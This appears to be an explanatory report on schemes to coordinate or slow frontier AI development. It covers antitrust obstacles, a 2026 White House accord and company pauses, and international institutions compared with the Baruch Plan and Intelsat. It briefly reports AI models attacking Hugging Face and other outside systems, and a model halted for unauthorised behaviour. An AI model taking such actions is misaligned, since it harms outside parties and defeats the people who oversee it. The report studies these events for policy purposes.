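OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If the trailing company joins the leader, the leader has one less reason to hurry. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. And when several companies are only months apart, each can claim to be the project the others should assist.

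Later proposals let every company keep competing. *Coordinated Pausing*, from 2023, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume once their precautions meet a safety threshold. The companies could do this under public pressure alone, by collective agreement, through a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or because a law requires it.

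The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey question did not cover whether a company should stop because a rival's model had failed. The scheme also gives developers a reason to test less rigorously, since the company that finds a danger has to stop its own work. A shared auditor would reduce that problem.

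In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement asks the American government to back international work on the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but it does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

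Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that signatories' comments on the statement's website show how little they had agreed on. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer that laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The signatures therefore show wide support for having a way to slow down, but not for any particular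 limit or for a government role in setting it.

Pachocki went further on 22 November, proposing that developers commit to common limits like those Altman and Brockman set out eight days later. He expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He did not specify the first limit or a date for it.

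### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Competitors that agree to slow AI development could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts interpret as banning only unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight explains how an agreement to slow down could violate Section 1.

Suppose three companies agree not to start a training run above a certain size before July. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that decided on its own to wait until July would not violate it. Competitors restrict output when they agree to produce less, or to produce something worse or later. AI companies compete largely by releasing better models sooner, so agreeing on a start date removes part of that competition, and customers may wait longer for a better product.

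A court would then judge the agreement in one of two ways. Some agreements, such as price fixing or an agreement whose only purpose is to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that the court condemns them without examining their effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers illegal per se.

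A safety argument can fail under the rule of reason too. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because it feared that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court struck down the rule, holding that a group could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that justified a joint slowdown by the dangers of racing would be making a similar argument. They could reply that they had not fixed prices and that unsafe models can hurt people who never bought them. But they would be taking a considerable risk, because a private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times its losses, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges for the clearest violations.

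An agreement's legal risk depends heavily on its wording. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The research agreement is much safer legally, but it leaves every company free to race, which is the problem a pacing agreement is supposed to solve.

Another statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives some protection to joint ventures in which companies carry out experiments, test products or exchange research findings. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the authorities within 90 days, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. Three AI companies could use the act to set up a shared laboratory that tests models for dangerous behaviour. But the act does not cover an agreement that restricts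 a partner's other research, such as a promise to postpone its next model, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. The act also protects organisations that set technical standards, but not the competing companies that take part in them, so it would give little protection to companies that agreed on Pachocki's common limits.

Only Congress could create a full exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that an agency can explain how it interprets the law and which cases it won't pursue, but cannot add an exception to a statute. States and private plaintiffs could still sue, so an exemption for pacing would have to protect companies from their lawsuits as well as federal ones. It would also have to name the limits that companies may agree on, because without clear boundaries the same meetings could cover prices or customers. Holland & Knight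 lists three limits Amodei has suggested, on the amount of training compute, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by asking Congress to impose a waiting period. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together, and a legal requirement is not an agreement between companies. But the companies would have to wait for Congress to act, and voluntary limits were meant to avoid that delay.

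### Whether companies need an exemption

In a September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said three days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He fears that established companies would use both to keep out competitors.

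Other current and former officials think existing law is enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, says legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don’t prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies said companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver for those talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

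The officials' examples mostly concern sharing information, such as warnings about a flaw that several models share. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to be able to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Mondaq's article accepts the comparison with cyber threats for sharing flaws and incident reports, but finds a coordinated slowdown harder to defend because it affects output and release dates. Kanter and Woodward are therefore probably right about most safety cooperation, but a joint limit on training probably does need more protection, as Amodei argues.

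Kanter also says that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. That may be true of a fault one company can fix by itself. It does not help a company that would like to slow down but expects its rivals to keep going.

By 7 October, the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that they met resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

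Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a much narrower bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from American models. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. Even if Congress passes it, the proposal would not protect companies that agreed to train more slowly.

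The Justice Department was also considering new guidance in September. Meanwhile, companies can use its business-review procedure, in which they describe a planned arrangement and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. A favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits, but it would help show the companies what the department will accept. They could submit a modest plan, such as a shared two-week waiting period, before attempting a larger one.

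### The White House Accord

Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, nor did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page document calls for four layers of oversight at each company. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which the White House announced in a statement reported by CNA.

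| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
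| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies still have to settle what they will monitor. The December statement refers to "critical areas", which nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the six companies could meet every date while each applying a different standard.

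Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it specifies no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says "it may make sense to codify" its steps later (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which could matter a good deal if the company needs government contracts or export licences.

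Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the accord with the voluntary commitments Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Those commitments also relied on companies to monitor themselves and did not prevent the incidents of 2026. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, says the drafters already knew in 2023 that pledges would not be enough. Sanger considers the role of outside experts in the new accord an improvement on the Biden agreement.

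None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work while it trained its next model as quickly as its chips allowed. But the signatories also promised to meet regularly and establish standards for safer systems. Altman wants to use those meetings to discuss perplexity as a shared measure, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. If the companies agreed on a limit there, Trump's signature would not protect them from a private antitrust suit.

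### The slowdowns of 2026

Several companies slowed parts of their work in 2026 without any joint agreement. Amodei believes such examples can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices because good researchers and some customers prefer a responsible company. He says that when recruits told other companies which practice had drawn them to Anthropic, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice.

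Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, offers some support for this approach. It promised stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and other leading companies then published similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. But publishing a policy is easy, and Anthropic later loosened its own. The 2023 policy had promised detailed warning signs for the next level of danger, which were due by the time Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025, but the company had not defined them. It said that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise.

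In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a larger commitment, its policy of pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A player in the trust dilemma behaves this way when it expects the other side to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same view across the industry in July, when no laboratory thought it could risk slowing down alone.

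Some of them then did so, at least briefly:

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
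| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Released four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November | Anthropic | Put off training its next model until at least January |

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of whether rivals will make sacrifices for each other's safety. It acted after its models had attacked outside systems, and it halted GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company with no interest in slowing AI development might do the same to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and complains that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

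Anthropic's delay is a better test because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January so that it would have more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

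Outsiders have to take the dates largely on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone will decide when it is ready. The post does note, as one piece of supporting evidence, that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the stock-market listing prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But the prospectus also shows that the decision was at least a month old when Amodei presented it as an example for others.

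Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. It has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it can detect misuse better. A delay in pretraining does not reduce this quarter's sales, but it will hurt the company later if a rival has a better model in the spring.

Google provides the clearest contrast. It released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article hostile to Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis had endorsed pacing two months earlier. Neon came out 12 days before Amodei announced the delay, and Google must have begun training these models well before that, so the releases are not evidence that Google took advantage of its rivals' restraint. Google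 may also have passed safety checks that outsiders cannot see, or postponed a later training run without announcing it.

The companies have followed each other most readily on measures that do not affect their schedules. OpenAI took only hours to match Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, and six companies signed the accord. Neither OpenAI nor Google had promised a matching delay in pretraining when Amodei published his second essay. Anthropic did not make its delay conditional on rivals matching it, so they could benefit without doing anything in return.

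A conditional promise would put more pressure on rivals. Tech Trenches dismisses an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because at least one rival never will. That objection is right if the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, where each company prefers to slow down if the others do, the pledge could work, but only if each company could tell when the others began training. Anthropic could start by letting its evaluators publish the start date of its own delayed training run.

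## A shared institution becomes the only gatekeeper

Each company that slowed down in 2026 decided for itself when to start again. Some people would rather give that decision to an institution that governments or companies run together. In October 2026, Altman described two such institutions to OpenAI's staff, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, which relies on a report in The Information. One would inspect AI projects much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. The other would bring the leading companies into a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre that many countries fund together. Altman called the laboratory the "Demis" plan, after Hassabis, but seemed to prefer the inspectorate. He also described a "terrible" outcome, in which one company gets far enough ahead to shut out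 the others.

Other proposals would create a club whose members receive chips, models or profits as long as they follow its rules. The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who votes | Who holds the weights | What members receive | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single laboratory (MAGIC) | No voting rule yet | The laboratory | Scientific results, later a share of economic gains | They cannot buy AI chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment |
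| Inspectorate ("IAEA for AI") | Depends on the treaty; MIRI's draft lets the United States and China each block decisions | Whoever trained the model | Permission to continue, and assurance about rivals | Under MIRI's draft, members normally refuse to sell them chips |
| Chips for Peace | Members negotiate standards; no voting rule yet | Mostly companies in member states | Chips, access to models, possibly money | They lose access to frontier chips and models |
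| Intelsat for AGI | Countries, in proportion to investment | Founding governments, each with an encrypted part | Profits, votes and chips | Cooperative countries get limited access and some profits; others lose all AI-related trade |

### A single laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one institution with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. Everyone else would be limited to 10^24 FLOP per training run, the same ceiling as in MIRI's treaty, but MAGIC would slowly build more capable models.

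Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. They would build slightly stronger models only after that succeeded, and would stop if they could not prove a model safe. They would have to pass strict background checks and would work on computers cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, says that innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial.

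Hausenloy and colleagues do not say which leaders would vote, or how. This matters because the vote would set the pace of the world's most advanced AI. They acknowledge that the ban works better if many countries join, but that sharing the research with all of them would make leaks more likely. They suggest letting every member take part in the ban and its benefits while only selected people see the most advanced work.

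One laboratory might find fewer good ideas than several competing ones. A network of up to nine laboratories would reduce this risk but would be harder to guard. Miotti has since emphasized prohibition, urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to act before another warning shot.

### An inspectorate

An inspectorate would leave laboratories and models under national control. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a weaker form, in which governments enforce agreed limits at home and an outside body only monitors them. In the stronger form, nobody can start a large training run without the body's permission.

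If several countries were allowed to train large models, they would give up less than under MAGIC, but inspectors would have to learn more about what each country was doing in order to distinguish permitted runs from prohibited ones. Under MAGIC, only one laboratory could train such models, so inspectors would mainly have to check that nobody else had enough chips.

An IAEA for AI that bound the United States and China would go well beyond the real IAEA, whose most invasive inspections fall largely on regional powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is not a clear case, because nuclear weapons were a better substitute. The ban also had no verification system, and the Soviet Union broke it. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the MIRI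 researchers cite as a precedent, had no inspectors either.

### A club with something to offer

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Members would regulate frontier developers on their own territory, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members. A central organisation would publish safety standards for members to write into their own laws. Its experts and other members would check compliance, and a country that broke the rules could lose its membership and supply of chips.

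The benefits have to be generous enough to attract members, but O'Keefe warns that a country might take them and then leave. This is a reason for the club to offer benefits it can withdraw, such as access to a model running in another country's data centre, rather than chips or weights, which it cannot easily recover.

O'Keefe expects the club to work best if private companies do most frontier development, since governments may be reluctant to restrain their own military programmes. If China learns to make enough advanced chips, expulsion from the club will no longer deter countries that can buy from China. The club might then have to admit China, and would have less to offer in return.

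*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, goes further and proposes that the club own the project. Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. It describes the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

The United States could have built such a system alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States reached an interim agreement with a small group of allies in 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and under the interim agreement its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important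 decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members, so some European countries had to agree. In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 its share could not exceed 40 per cent. Intelsat had a near-monopoly for more than a decade. But its members' armed forces built separate satellites for secret communications, and governments would probably want their own AI for similar reasons.

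In the AI version, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for cooperative countries and sell the remaining 23 per cent. Members would need the project's approval to train any model above 10^27 FLOP elsewhere.

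The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The United States could block these alone, and so could any four of the other founders acting together. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, barely enough to pass a major decision without outside support.

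### The Baruch Plan

Governments once came close to trying a monopoly of this kind. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal considered how to put the technology under international control. Its advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The group concluded that inspection alone would fail, partly because countries would keep arguing over which nuclear work was peaceful.

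Their report, described in detail in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), proposed a United Nations body called the Atomic Development Authority. It would own all the world's uranium and thorium mines, along with the plants that refined these metals or produced material for bombs. Only the authority could do dangerous work, including research on weapons. Countries could run power stations with "denatured" fuel, which the advisers wrongly believed would be useless for bombs. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that no single country would end up with most of them if the system collapsed.

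According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and Soviet cooperation more than on punishment. The American who presented the plan to the United Nations changed this. Bernard Baruch, a financier, told delegates on 14 June that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. His version left mining and refining to private companies and added severe penalties. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko answered with a plan that reversed the order of concessions:

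| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Soviet Union opens its resources to a survey | Countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
| Later steps | The authority takes over dangerous work, and the United States eventually gives up its bombs | Committees organise the exchange of information and oversee compliance |
| Penalties | Swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
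| Security Council veto | Does not apply | Applies |

Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped halfway after giving up very little. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

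The United States and the Soviet Union argued most about the formal veto, though it probably mattered little, since the only real penalty for a great power was war. In December 1946, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect blocked it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough on its own. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946, the Americans had lost hope and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets were doing the same, and also hoped to learn about the American programme. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

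Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouragement from the episode, concluding that a frightening technology can lead governments to adopt very radical proposals and that even hard-headed officials may support them. They also warn against reading too much into a single case. Governments controlled nuclear technology in the 1940s, whereas private companies lead AI development and far more people know how to do it. Hiroshima had also shown everyone what the bomb could do, but there may be no comparable warning about AI before it is too late.

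*Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends designing AI agreements that make giving it up easier. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

### What non-proliferation achieved

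Governments eventually adopted partial measures. They created the IAEA in 1957 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but vaguely promised to pursue disarmament.

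In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea left before testing its first bomb in 2006. Kennedy's figure was a warning rather than a careful forecast, so the whole difference cannot be credited to the treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute much of the treaty's success to the great powers, which protected countries that complied and threatened those that did not.

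The system did much less about the race between the countries that already had the bomb. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and to more than 60,000 in the 1980s. They eventually shrank, partly because extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack.

For AI, this record offers more hope of keeping newcomers out, as Chips for Peace would try to do, than of restraining the United States and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that non-proliferation could be enough if the leaders have less reason to take risks as AI improves, for instance because they have learned to build safe systems and gain little from unsafe ones. If each advance keeps bringing a large advantage, the leaders will keep racing each other even if newcomers are kept out.

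### Getting there before rivals do

A monopoly removes the race only if it begins before rivals can build the technology themselves. The Baruch Plan met that condition and still failed. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. A government that expects to have its own bomb soon has little reason to accept permanent outside control. The leading country may also overestimate its lead, as President Truman did when he insisted that the Soviets would never build a bomb.

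Several rival AI developers already have similar capabilities. MAGIC's threshold dates from 2023, and dozens of models have since passed it. A monopoly founded now would be too late to keep rivals from reaching today's capabilities, but it could still come before they build superintelligence or models that improve themselves without human help.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and the few other countries where most advanced development takes place could first impose their own bans, then build the consortium on them without waiting for a worldwide treaty. Forethought would start with a small group and an interim agreement, as Intelsat did, and would draft the terms now in case political opinion suddenly shifts. But even Intelsat's two years are four times the American lead that the MIRI researchers estimated.

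Forethought would widen the shared project's lead by funding training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would make AI arrive sooner, which Forethought accepts because a larger lead would let the project pause for a few months at the most dangerous moments. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that if larger AI projects have an advantage, the shared project might get so far ahead that rivals would see no point in trying to catch up.

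The plan has an advantage over export controls: it would end the rivalry between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because their governments would allow only one project. But if China stayed out, it would face a richer competitor that was deliberately speeding up. Forethought proposes inviting China as an ordinary member and leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Beijing would still have to accept an American majority, and it might prefer to race or to steal the weights.

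The United States might not join either. Forethought thinks American allies could offer money, talent and secure supplies, or threaten to withhold the Dutch lithography machines that chipmakers need. These threats would be more persuasive if leaders believed that AI was about to start improving itself very rapidly. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as just another major technology, like electricity, which would give them less reason to share control.

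### Keeping control of the institution

The institution could become dangerous if one government captured it, an extreme case of the concentration of power that critics of many AI controls fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that training runs could require digital keys from several major powers. They also propose putting the data centres where any major power could destroy them in an emergency. A government would probably rather give its rival a key to this shared facility than to its own national network, so the idea is easier to accept than the mutual veto over domestic chips.

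Forethought's version would put half the data centres in the United States and give every founding government access to kill switches. The founders would split the encrypted weights so that nobody could use the model unless six of the nine agreed. These measures would make it harder for Washington to seize the project. But if each founder could use the kill switch alone, New Zealand could halt the whole project in a dispute about trade. And unless the rules required American consent, six allies could unlock the model without the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

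## The case against building any gate

The US government has rejected much weaker limits than a shared laboratory, and the Chinese government objects to most of what American companies have proposed. Other opponents distrust the companies or whoever would control the gate. Some of their objections would apply to any limit on AI, while others depend on how the limit works.

### The leader loses by opening up

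The day after Amodei published his September essay, President Trump said he wanted to preserve the American lead because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but said that unnamed "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. On 26 September, after talks with Xi Jinping, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put its lead at one to two years and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

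Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, explains in an essay on restraining AI development how international oversight could expose a country's secrets. Before an international body could let a country take its next step, it would have to study the evidence that the step was safe, and that evidence might include the methods behind the country's lead. A domestic regulator can keep one company's secrets from another, but if some of an international body's staff came from China, the US government would assume that its secrets had leaked. A joint gate could therefore shrink the leading country's advantage even if its rival kept every promise. Carlsmith also thinks that people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint might help an authoritarian government gain lasting dominance.

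A small lead makes any delay look dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". But Trump's estimate of the lead is at least 12 months. If Trump is right, American developers could go through several of Amodei's waiting periods without losing their lead.

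The best reply is that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The measured gap is only six or seven months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American compute or automated research would probably shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

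The 13-month estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of how compute affects progress. The reply also works better for a slowdown than for a complete stop, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up.

Carlsmith disputes that the leader should race whatever its rival does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if the leader builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to the leader and a world it dominates is worth 1. Racing alone is then worth 0.5. Joint restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that neither side dominates, so the leader should prefer restraint if it values that world at more than

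0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 56 per cent

of its own victory. If the rival is going to race anyway, the same figures favour getting there first. Trump, who thinks the warnings are exaggerated, would use much lower risks, and a better-designed gate would not change his answer.

A government could also defend racing as temporary by saying it will slow down once its lead is large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be. None had a clear answer. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against limits, because new fears about China can always make the present lead seem too small. Officials who do intend to slow down could name the lead at which they would do so.

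### The follower stays second

Chinese critics see pacing as a way to keep China behind. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made the mildest official criticism, complaining of "fearmongering". The Commerce Ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Responding to American complaints about distillation, the ministry also accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press reports. A top security official wrote an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He published it on the same day as Amodei's, so it was probably not a reply.

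The state-run *Global Times* went further than the ministries. The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from its editorial, although Alberto, who writes the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, attributes it to Xi. The editorial also claimed that the essay's true aim was to "curb China's AI development" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Three days later the newspaper quoted Chinese experts who saw the same aim on both sides of the American debate over slowing down (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026).

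According to Stan, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang complains that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asks what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute. Amodei has no easy answer, because his plan would require China to accept both the shared limits and the restrictions that apply only to China.

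Whether the follower loses depends on the gate:

| Gate | Likely effect on the American lead | Who has more reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Widens it or slows its loss | China |
| Both sides freeze their stocks of chips | Preserves the ratio between them | China |
| Waiting periods for American companies only | Narrows it, though perhaps only a little | United States |
| One training ceiling for all, below today's level | Removes most of it | United States |

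No single gate can both keep China in second place and give away the American lead. A negotiator could therefore combine measures that favour different sides, for example by relaxing export controls in exchange for a common ceiling. Amodei's plan would rule out that trade.

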